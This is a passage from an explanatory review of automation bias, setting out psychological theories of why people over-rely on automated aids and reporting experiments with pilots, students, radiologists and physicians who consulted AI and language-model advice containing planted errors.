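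This kind of independence takes time and sometimes equipment, so an organisation may have to reserve it for decisions where an error would do serious harm. Having two people look at the same screen takes fewer resources and may still catch a misread number or a wrongly pressed button, but it offers much less protection when the number on the screen is wrong.

The most direct way to measure verification is to plant errors and count how many of them people catch. Missed alerts and wrong advice need separate counts, because people in the Berlin experiments could improve at catching one without improving at the other. Even if a crew catches all of 20 planted errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Planting more errors would narrow that range, but it would also put the crew on guard.

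## Explanations of automation bias and disputes over the concept

Counting missed errors measures how well people check an aid, but doesn't explain why they fail. Psychologists have proposed four main causes: people save mental effort, believe the machine's judgement is better than their own, share responsibility with it, or focus on other tasks. Several can operate at once, but they lead to different expectations about experts.

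### Four causes and what they imply about expertise

Mosier and Skitka explain automation bias as a way of saving effort. People tend to put no more thought into a decision than it seems to need, and they can use an aid's output instead of searching for information themselves. Experts should have some advantage because they know which gauges to read and can check quickly. But years with a good aid also give them more reason to think checking is unnecessary. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in the 1998 study of airline pilots, more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. That study had only 25 pilots, so the finding is a weak basis for a general rule. The effort-saving account does not easily explain why the Berlin students checked more after a night without sleep, since tired people should have had the most reason to save effort.

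Most evidence that people credit machines with superior authority comes from outside the workplace. Dijkstra and colleagues found that 84 students rated identical advice as more objective and rational when it supposedly came from a computer. In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, players judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Of those who thought it very unlikely, 6 per cent cooperated anyway. This rose to 44 per cent when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged them to cooperate, while advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

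If misplaced respect for the machine causes automation bias, expertise should help a good deal, because experts know more about their own ability and the machine's limits. But expertise could also make them trust the machine too little. People who have watched an algorithm make mistakes sometimes reject its advice even when it is more accurate than they are.

Skitka's desktop flights gave this account some support. Students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions had followed fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. But the students made these estimates afterwards, and anyone who had caught wrong instructions would remember more of them. In a later paper, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found only a weak relationship between commission errors and a belief that computers make better decisions. The relationship had been strong in their earlier work, where all the contrary information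 was easy to see. They suggested that effort and vigilance have more influence when people must look for that information.

The shared-responsibility explanation extends social loafing to machines, suggesting that operators make less effort because the aid is also monitoring. Skill does not protect against this. A professional duty might, if people expect to answer personally for accuracy, but tests of accountability found a benefit among non-pilots and not among pilots. Skitka's students handed over responsibility even though she had told them that every decision was theirs.

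The fourth cause is competition for attention. In the 1993 gauge experiment, people neglected the automated gauges only when they had other tasks to do. Expertise should help if practice makes those other tasks easier, though an employer may then give experts more work. Competition cannot be the whole explanation, because a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in people doing a single task, particularly in medicine.

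People may become complacent without having any particular attitude towards the machine. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation based on a network of simple connected units. The simulation reproduced the basic complacency effect, the influence of task complexity, and the benefits of variable reliability and of periodically handing control back to the operator. This is only modest support, because matching known results is easier than predicting new ones. But if ordinary learning leads people to stop monitoring, long experience with a reliable aid could make them worse at monitoring, and short spells of manual work could restore the habit.

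### The integrated model

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined these ideas in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They argued that automation complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Their model works in stages:

1. The aid's reliability and consistency, and the person's attitudes to technology, create a tendency to attend less closely to the aid. Parasuraman and Manzey call this "complacency potential".
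2. Workload, competing tasks and the person's state affect how far the tendency shows in behaviour.
3. The person then looks at less of the relevant information, or looks at it without taking it in.
4. If the aid is right, nothing happens. If it is wrong, the person may miss a problem or follow bad advice.
5. An uneventful outcome strengthens the tendency, and a noticed failure weakens it.

The feedback in the last stage could make a very reliable aid hard to monitor. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 uses, a person who stops checking will usually get hundreds of good results before anything goes wrong, each of which will make checking seem unnecessary. In the Berlin experiments, one early failure led to more checking, but a longer run of correct diagnoses did not lead to more errors, so the experiments support the effect of failures better than the effect of successes.

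Attention in this model means more than where a person looks. Duley and colleagues tested this in 1997 by laying the automated gauges over the display that participants used for steering. Participants who were steering were already looking where a fault would appear, but they still missed failures of the automation. Reichenbach and colleagues connect this result with the students who opened the right readings but could not report them correctly. The layout guaranteed only that the gauges were in view, and a person can follow a moving target without reading the gauge behind it. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that moving an instrument to the centre of the screen will be enough. It also confirms that eye-movement records, like those of the air traffic controllers, cannot show what a person took in.

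Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts and novices are both susceptible to automation bias, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They are right that training and instructions cannot eliminate the bias, but both can reduce it. Skitka's briefing lowered commission errors, and Bahner's practice with missed alarms lowered omission errors.

The model includes so many features of the aid, the person and the situation that almost any result can fit it, and it gives no quantities. It doesn't predict, for example, whether ten years in a control room will halve errors or increase them. It is more useful as a list of things an experiment should measure or hold constant.

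### Failing to look or discounting what is there

A person who follows wrong advice may have missed the contrary evidence, or may have seen it and given it too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios that showed the computer's reading and the gauges' reading side by side and stated the reliability of each. If people still favoured the computer, they must have been giving the gauges too little weight.

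In the aeroplane scenario, the 70 students who had to choose which engine to shut down did not favour the computer over the gauges. They averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). The distance to the nearest airport, which determined how dangerous a mistake would be, made no difference.

Skitka then had students choose between acting and doing nothing, rather than between two actions. She asked 69 other students to imagine driving home at night in a new luxury car. For half of them, the car's computer warned that the engine was overheating and told them to stop, while the gauges read normal. For the rest, the gauges showed overheating and the computer showed no problem. A third group, of 61 students, played a nuclear reactor supervisor deciding whether to order an emergency shutdown that could leave thousands of people without electricity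 for hours. The warning again came from the computer for half of them and from the gauges for the rest.

The students still showed no overall preference for the computer, averaging −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor, but they did prefer to act. In the reactor scenario, the averages imply that they chose to shut down in 68 per cent of choices when the computer advised it and 69 per cent when the gauges did. The preference was stronger when an overheating reactor might release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students tended to stop for a warning from either source in a safe neighbourhood, but showed no such preference in a dangerous one, where stopping was itself risky.

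This preference for action could also explain some commission errors. Pilots who believed the false engine fire warning had to shut down the engine, while the normal readings required no action. In Skitka's desktop flights, following the wrong instructions also meant doing something, when the gauges usually showed that nothing needed to be done. People might have made some of these errors without trusting the machine too much. But a bias towards action cannot explain the errors in Berlin, because a real fault had occurred and the students had to order some repair. It is also a poor explanation for the pilots who stalled after wrong advice about ice, since they too had to respond somehow.

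Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mostly because they fail to look at the evidence. She found this encouraging, because designers can make evidence easier to notice, whereas it would be very hard to stop people from discounting evidence they had seen.

The scenarios support this only in part, because they don't show what the same students would do if they had to find the evidence while steering. They also leave out the possibility that people look at the evidence without taking it in, which accounted for four of the 11 errors in the later Berlin experiment. Only one of those 11 students knowingly discounted the evidence, so Skitka was probably right that discounting is the less common failure, at least in tasks of this kind.

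She also looked for personality traits that might identify people likely to follow the computer, but found none that an employer could use to select staff. Those who followed it were slightly more closed-minded in the aeroplane scenario, less tolerant of ambiguity in the car scenario, and fonder of order in the reactor scenario. The correlations were all about 0.26, and none recurred in another scenario. With about ten traits tested in each scenario, there was about a 40 per cent chance that at least one would reach significance by luck.

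### When checking is worth its cost

Some failures to check may not be mistakes. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often a well-organised operator would check. Someone with many instruments to watch must leave each one unchecked for a while. If the best schedule is to read a gauge every five minutes, and a fault shows for only one minute, even a perfect operator will miss it about four times in five. They wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", as quoted in *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on safety investigations.

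The same reasoning applies to a single piece of advice. A check is worth making when

p × d × C > k

where p is the chance that the aid is wrong, d is the chance that the check will catch the error, C is the cost of an uncaught error and k is the cost of the check.

Suppose that an aid is wrong once in 1,000 uses, and that a two-minute check catches 80 per cent of its errors. An uncaught error costs the organisation £50,000 but the operator only £1,000, in retraining and a mark on her record. The check costs each of them £2, the organisation in wages and the operator in effort and lost time.

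| | Organisation | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an uncaught error | £50,000 | £1,000 |
| Average saving from a check | £40.00 | £0.80 |
| Cost of a check | £2.00 | £2.00 |
| Checking pays if the aid is wrong more often than | 1 in 20,000 uses | 1 in 400 uses |

Both have reasoned correctly, yet the organisation should want the check and the operator should skip it. The same disagreement will arise over any aid with an error rate between 1 in 400 and 1 in 20,000. The organisation can narrow the gap by making checks quicker or by making the operator answer for more of the loss. A licence does the second, since an officer who might lose her career would put the personal cost far above £1,000. She might then check more than her employer would like. This is the best theoretical reason to expect professionals to behave differently from students, and it depends more on their responsibility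 than on their skill.

The calculation also requires an estimate of how often the aid is wrong, and an operator needs long experience to make one. To be 95 per cent confident that an aid errs less than once in 20,000 uses, an operator would need to see about 60,000 correct outputs in a row. At ten uses a day and 220 working days a year, that would take 27 years, even if she recognised every error. A hundred colleagues who pooled their records could do it in just over three months. So an experienced operator may sincerely believe that an aid is too good to need checking without having enough evidence to know.

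The value of d can also be much lower than it appears. The Royal Majesty's officers plotted their position every hour from the receiver that was wrong, so the plotting could not reveal that error and d was zero. Someone who opens a reading without taking it in spends the full time of a check but gets little of the benefit.

Rational reliance is a plausible explanation when people are busy and their aid almost never fails. It is less convincing for Skitka's students, who guessed that about 18 per cent of the aid's instructions were wrong. They could have checked each instruction with a glance at gauges on the same screen, which they knew to be infallible. Given their guess, they should have checked nearly every instruction, unless they thought looking away would badly harm their steering, yet they followed most of the wrong ones.

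### What happens to redundancy

Organisations often add an aid to a human task, or a human to an automated task, so that each can catch the other's failures. Engineers estimate the benefit by multiplying the two failure rates, which is valid only if the failures are independent.

Skitka's aid failed to announce six events in 100. Students working without an aid missed 3 per cent of those six events, and students who had the aid missed about 41 per cent. (Her discussion gives the aided students' accuracy as 65 per cent, but an average of 2.44 misses out of six makes it 59.) If the unaided rate of 3 per cent applied to all 100 events, the possibilities would be:

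| Who is watching | Calculation | Events unnoticed in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The aid alone | 100 × 6% | 6 |
| A person alone | 100 × 3% | 3 |
| Both, if the person watches as well as before | 6 × 3% | 0.18 |
| Both, as the students behaved | 6 × 41% | About 2.4 |

A designer who assumed that the person and the aid miss events independently would expect the aid to reduce unnoticed events from three per 100 to fewer than 0.2. It would actually reduce them to about 2.4, so about four fifths of the expected benefit would be lost. If people with the aid had missed more than half of the events it failed to announce, they would have done better without it.

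The table assumes that people notice every event the aid announces. It covers only whether they noticed events, because Skitka counted any response, right or wrong, as a sign that a student had seen the event. The aid had other benefits, including more correct responses overall. The exact figures are specific to students at a desktop computer, but the designer's error arises whenever an organisation judges from a person's unaided performance how well that person will back up a machine.

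### Whether complacency explains anything

Sidney Dekker, with David Woods in 2002 and Erik Hollnagel in 2004, objected that complacency is a "folk model", an everyday idea in technical language. An investigator who explains a missed warning by complacency, and then explains complacency as overtrust or overconfidence, has only replaced one term with another without identifying a measurable process. If the missed warning is the only evidence of complacency, no observation could prove the explanation wrong.

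Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending the concept of trust in automation and the related concepts of mental workload and situation awareness. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily responses and people's own ratings, separately from how well a task goes, so claims about trust can be tested and shown to be false.

The Berlin experiments support the reply. In Bahner's experiment, the students who later followed the wrong diagnosis had already been opening far fewer of the necessary readings than those who caught it. The researchers could therefore identify insufficient checking before any error occurred, and it was associated with later errors. If the two groups had checked equally, the explanation would have failed.

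Dekker's objection still applies to accident reports. Nobody had measured how the Detroit crew monitored their aircraft on earlier flights, so the investigators inferred the crew's reliance on the warning system from the missed checklist, which that reliance was supposed to explain. Moray and Inagaki's standard is also harder to meet than the one used in Berlin, where the researchers treated every unopened reading as a shortfall. A student who opened 92 per cent of the readings may have been saving time sensibly. To show otherwise, an experiment would have to specify how much time checks take and how much harm errors do, then compare people's checking with the best possible strategy.

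### Negligence and deference

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that what is morally wrong with automation bias depends on how the person treated the evidence. Someone who never looked at contrary evidence was negligent, while someone who considered it and still followed the aid deferred to the machine, treating its judgement as more credible than their own. They regard this deference as a different kind of failure, because people keep a human in charge of grave decisions so that someone will weigh the reasons in the particular case. An operator who says only that the system is usually right has given a reason to trust it in general but no reason for the particular decision.

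They consider the objection that such deference is often rational, because a person who is unsure and knows that the aid has a good record may be right to prefer its answer. They reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's abilities justify, and that the user's lack of confidence does not change those abilities.

The reply is sound as a definition but hard to apply to a single decision. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest judging whether trust was well placed by whether people's decisions with the system turned out to be correct. That is reasonable over many decisions, but in a single case it brings back the problem Dekker identified, because a sensible decision to follow a good aid will sometimes turn out badly. The judgement then has to rest on what the operator knew beforehand, including any specific reason to doubt the aid.

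They also argue that deference can make a person's actions less autonomous. This is clearest when operators follow an aid they are confident is wrong, because they are acting against their own beliefs. It is less clear when operators are unsure. For those cases, Jovchevski and colleagues point to people who keep deferring while evidence of the aid's errors accumulates, and to workplaces that require a long justification for departing from the aid's advice but none for accepting it. Such a rule would discourage even well-trained professionals from disagreeing with the aid.

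Explaining the aid's reasoning does not reliably reduce automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which explanations did not consistently make people less willing to accept wrong suggestions and sometimes made them more willing. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, people trusted an aid more after learning why it might make mistakes, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer to slow the user down, either with prompts to reflect or with signals that a particular output may be unreliable and needs checking against other sources. They recommend these measures for tasks without severe time pressure, which would exclude a missile crew with a minute to decide.

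## Experiments and trials with clinicians

Most experiments on automation bias in medicine have tested radiologists. A biopsy or later scan can confirm the correct reading of an image, so researchers can tell when a radiologist has followed wrong advice from a computer. Other trials have tested physicians who consult chatbots about written cases.

### Cancers the software did not mark

Hospitals were using software to mark suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) long before current AI. In 2004 Alberdi and colleagues studied cancers that one such program failed to mark. Readers detected 46 per cent of them without the program and 21 per cent with it. American clinics adopted the technology widely, but Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women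 did not find the expected benefit. He partly blames how radiologists read alongside the software.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with a current commercial AI system. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with the AI marking areas it rated as suspicious. The researchers chose a set on which the AI was often wrong, missing the cancer in 14 cases and marking a harmless area in another 14.

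On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71 per cent unaided (about ten cancers) to 39 per cent with the AI (between five and six). But they did better with the AI on the false alarms, correctly clearing 39 per cent of these normal mammograms compared with 21 per cent unaided, so they were evidently not accepting everything the AI marked.

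But the readers may have become less willing to recall women for further tests, which would explain both the extra missed cancers and the drop in false alarms. Everyone used the AI in the second session, so the experiment cannot fully separate the AI's effect from the effect of seeing the cases again.

The readers' eye movements suggest that the AI did affect them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that their gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. On the cancers it missed, they looked at 0.44 points a second instead of 0.47. Pesapane writes that the mechanism was a narrower visual search. But a fall of about 6 per cent seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections, so many readers probably looked in the right place and judged what they saw differently.

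### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested the effect of wrong advice rather than missing prompts. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

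| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The study had no unaided condition. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) makes clear that the figure of about 80 per cent in the third column is accuracy with correct advice. The advice probably raised that figure, so the fall to 20 or 45 per cent doesn't measure how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone. The results for correct and wrong advice also appear to come from different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder.

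The last column combines the other two in the proportion of 28 right suggestions to 12 wrong ones. Overall, the suggestions harmed inexperienced readers only if they would have classified more than 62 per cent of the mammograms correctly by themselves. For very experienced readers, the threshold was 71 per cent. Both groups could plausibly have exceeded these thresholds, but the experiment can't confirm that either would have.

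It is still good evidence that radiologists followed wrong suggestions. If they had ignored the suggestions, accuracy should have been similar in both columns, unless the 12 mammograms were exceptionally difficult. Difficulty alone also wouldn't explain why inexperienced readers leaned much further than the others towards suggestions that were too high.

Clinicians can categorise a finding correctly and still choose the wrong treatment, or the reverse, so a study that scores only the categories can miss the effect of wrong AI advice. In a 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw AI estimates of cancer risk. Wrong estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of their BI-RADS categories, but significantly worsened their decisions about what to do next. In 19.4 per cent of cases where residents had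 chosen the right category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to agree with the AI.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Pesapane's own team in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, and then with AI and a heatmap showing which parts of the image had influenced it. The sessions were at least a month apart. The researchers had shifted 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible.

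When the radiologists saw the altered recommendation before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings, or 36.1 per cent. They might have made some of these errors without the AI, since their unaided accuracy was 86.2 per cent even on the cases where the researchers had not altered the advice. The result shows that plausible errors can mislead specialists, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in a clinic, because half of the mammograms showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening.

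### False alarms and poor advice on other images

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine radiologists found aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on scans of the brain's arteries. Each radiologist read the same 20 scans with and without a commercial AI system, at least four weeks apart. They used the AI for half of each session, so the AI reading did not always come second. The AI gave at least one false alarm on ten of the scans, usually for a harmless loop or widening of a vessel.

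The three inexperienced readers had up to a year of neuroradiology experience. They rated the places where the AI raised false alarms as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. They recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with AI and nine times without. The three moderately experienced readers rated these places as certainly normal in 18 of 30 readings without AI and 14 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. For the three very experienced readers, the figure was 19 of 30 both with and without AI.

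The same AI also raised the inexperienced readers' sensitivity from 69 to 100 per cent. For them, it reduced missed aneurysms but increased unnecessary follow-up, and the readers agreed that a missed aneurysm was the more serious error. All three groups read faster with the AI.

The experiment tested the AI's false alarms rather than its misses. Many of the readers assumed the makers had tuned the software not to miss aneurysms and showed little concern that it might miss one. Two also said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up a positive AI result they doubted, so they might follow an aid without believing it, as the Canadian judges and lawyers might.

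In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used an AI that had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 arm and hand examinations in their experiment. The participants were 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes report on them. Each participant looked at three examinations, first without advice, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and confidence level.

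When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13 points for the students and 14.7 for the qualified radiographers. When it was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0 per cent before the advice to 49.4 per cent after it, and the qualified radiographers' fell from 68.6 to 64.3 per cent. These losses are far smaller than those in the BI-RADS experiment, partly because they are measured against unaided answers instead of answers given with correct advice. The radiographers had also given their own answer before seeing the AI's, and their trust in it declined during the study.

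The losses are uncertain, because the qualified radiographers made only 39 final decisions when the AI diagnosis was wrong, and accuracy varied greatly between examinations. Many participants viewed the images on phones or home computers rather than clinical screens, which may explain their low unaided accuracy. Seeing the images more than once could also explain some of the improvement when the AI was right.

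Reviews cite similar experiments elsewhere in medicine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic task with 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after a warning that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to make errors on hard cases. The same review found no comparable experiment with sonographers scanning patients in real time.

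### How much experience helps

Wrong advice had less effect on more experienced clinicians in all the studies that compared experience levels. In the BI-RADS experiment, accuracy was 60 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones for inexperienced readers, and 37 points lower for very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in practice. Among radiographers, wrong advice lowered scores by 9.6 points for students and 4.3 for qualified staff. In Pesapane's experiment, the least experienced radiologists followed the altered advice in 41.7 per cent of cases and the most experienced in 30.0 per cent.

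How much protection experience gives is much less certain. The very experienced group had only five radiologists in the BI-RADS experiment, three in the aneurysm experiment and two in Pesapane's. In Pesapane's experiment, the most and least experienced groups differed by about seven readings out of 60, and one unusually careful or trusting person could account for most of that gap. The lack of change among three aneurysm specialists doesn't show that specialists in general are immune, especially as very experienced breast radiologists accepted many wrong suggestions.

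Experience may protect clinicians better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses. An expert can examine a marked area and use knowledge of normal anatomy to dismiss it, but has no particular place to apply that knowledge when the AI marks nothing. The screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, fit this pattern. They rejected more of the AI's false alarms than they had unaided but missed many more of the cancers it overlooked. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies compared experienced and inexperienced readers on both types of error.

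### Physicians consulting a language model

A large language model is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its diagnostic advice can be harder to check than a mark on an image, because the physician may have to reason through the whole case to find an error.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. The recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for half the physicians and no planted errors for the rest.

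Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They marked the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Participants who saw the planted errors averaged 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). With the planted errors, the participating physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent without them.

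These averages include three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, the loss on those was about twice as large, or 28 points after adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger still for the physicians who did.

Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show how physicians would have done without it. If they would have averaged about 73 per cent unaided, the chatbot did them no net harm, even though it was wrong on half the cases. Its errors would still have mattered to the patients in those cases. The trial also had no untrained group, so, as Sánchez points out, it shows that the course did not prevent the errors but can't show whether it reduced them.

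As in the flight simulators, frequent errors may have made some participants more wary. But they had no patient to examine and no test results to wait for, and a real patient's symptoms might contradict the advice in ways that a written case cannot.

In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six complex written cases. Some had only conventional resources, and the others also had GPT-4. Sánchez reports median scores of 74 per cent without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it. After adjustment, scores were 2 points higher with GPT-4, with a confidence interval from 4 points lower to 8 points higher. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

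The trial did not test automation bias, because the researchers had not planted errors in GPT-4's answers. But the physicians would have scored much closer to GPT-4's 92 per cent if they had deferred to it, so they seem to have made too little use of good advice. They may have dismissed correct suggestions, asked poor questions or stuck with their first diagnosis, though the trial did not test these explanations. The result makes it hard to defend describing physicians in general as over-reliant, even though planted errors misled those in Pakistan.

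Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, presented as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. These trials may therefore partly measure clinicians' willingness to take advice from any source that seems competent.

Written cases also leave out the timing of advice in a consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised simulation in which the AI made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient. It too reports a sign of over-reliance. Advice this early could influence which questions a physician asks, and so which contrary evidence comes to light.

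### Warnings, heatmaps and reading first

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a safeguard on another 72 physicians with AI training. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six written cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. For each case, this half saw a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average assessment of three other language models.

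The physicians with these warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. If the benefit came entirely from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points on each. That is roughly half the loss that the planted errors caused in the 2025 trial, though the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT. The interval includes both a slight benefit and almost complete protection. The trial also can't show whether the light, the rating or the general statement about accuracy produced most of the benefit.

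The warnings depended on the other models detecting ChatGPT's errors. They may detect an error a researcher has inserted more easily than one ChatGPT makes by itself, because language models are trained on much of the same material and may share mistakes. If all four models accept the same wrong diagnosis, the light will be green. The Royal Majesty's autopilot gave similar false reassurance when it agreed with the ship's GPS receiver. Testing the warnings on ChatGPT's natural errors would show how serious this problem is.

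Evidence on heatmaps is mixed. In Pesapane's experiment, the rate at which radiologists followed altered advice that they saw first fell from 36.1 to 17.8 per cent when heatmaps were added. The heatmaps came in the final session, so practice may have contributed to the fall. The adjusted estimate was also smaller than the raw difference, as the reported odds ratio of 0.56 would reduce a rate of 36 per cent to about 24 per cent.

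In the radiography experiment, by contrast, heatmaps lowered accuracy on images that contained a fracture or other abnormality, from about 66 to 58 per cent. That AI was much less accurate, and a heatmap from a poor system may direct attention to the wrong place. Its stated confidence could also mislead, as when it gave a wrong diagnosis with 99.3 per cent confidence. Pesapane himself warns that heatmaps show which parts of an image an AI relied on but not why, and that they can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

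He also advises radiologists to form their own reading before looking at the AI's, calling this the cheapest protection available. His experiment offers little support for that advice. When radiologists read the mammogram before seeing an altered recommendation, they inappropriately changed their answer in 33.9 per cent of cases, close to the 36.1 per cent in which radiologists followed a recommendation they had seen first. The two figures measure slightly different errors, but they suggest that an initial judgement offers little protection if radiologists readily abandon it. Recording the first reading would at least let a hospital see when they had changed their answer.

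Changing an answer after seeing the AI's advice can be the right decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of radiology residents, some changed a BI-RADS category because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, while others did so because they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. Residents who became more confident without changing the category usually did so because they trusted the AI. A safeguard that discouraged every change would therefore prevent useful corrections as well as errors.

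### Results with AI in use

The laboratory experiments included many more AI errors than a hospital would accept. To judge whether AI helps patients overall, researchers need to compare whole systems of care, counting the AI's correct advice as well as its mistakes.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, made such a comparison by randomly assigning women to AI-supported reading or the standard practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Sánchez, the analysis of 105,934 women found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without it. Radiologists' reading workload was 44 per cent lower with AI support.

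The extra detections could have hidden a new problem if radiologists were overlooking cancers that the AI had missed. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, provide a partial check. Their rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial found no sign of a large increase in missed cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI support and 73.8 per cent with standard reading, and both groups had 98.5 per cent of healthy women correctly cleared.

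A radiologist quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) emphasised that women in the AI group had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers. The confidence interval is too wide to establish that reduction, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI support was not materially worse. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm. Another expert in the same discussion noted that American clinics do not routinely have two radiologists read each mammogram, so the comparison may not apply there.

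The results of MASAI and the experiments on automation bias are compatible, because AI support can increase the total number of cancers detected even if radiologists miss more of the cancers that the AI fails to mark. Suppose that an AI fails to mark one cancer in ten, and that radiologists' detection of those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in the study of NHS readers. This would reduce detection across all cancers by 3.2 points, and AI support would still increase the total if it raised detection of the other nine tenths by more than about 3.6 points. In the NHS readers' test set, the AI had missed 14 of 40 cancers, so offsetting the same 32-point fall would require a gain of more than 17 points on the rest.

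Smaller studies have also found benefits. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 screening radiologists from ten institutions read mammograms with and without an approved AI system. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports that the AI improved their accuracy and helped them concentrate on suspicious areas. Pesapane describes another study, published a week after the one on NHS readers, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to breast specialists in detecting cancer.

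Radiologists using AI in practice can also trust it too little. ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of about 55,000 women at a Stockholm hospital, included an AI's findings in routine screening. Iversen (2025) reports in *Study finds radiologists less likely to recall breast cancer cases* that radiologists were less likely to recall women with cancer if only the AI had flagged them. In those cases, radiologists would have found more cancers by deferring to the AI more often.

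Trials in colonoscopy also found a benefit from AI. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, AI prompts raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. In another trial of 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent. A doctor can check a prompt quickly by looking again at the marked spot. Sánchez suggests that this may be why AI has helped more in these tasks than in open-ended diagnosis, a plausible explanation that has not been tested.

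Routine use of AI may also affect how doctors perform without it. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of unaided colonoscopies during the three months before AI came into routine use, and in 22.4 per cent during the three months after. Any effect of AI here would be a loss of skill or vigilance rather than automation bias, because the doctors had no aid to follow. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain some of the fall.

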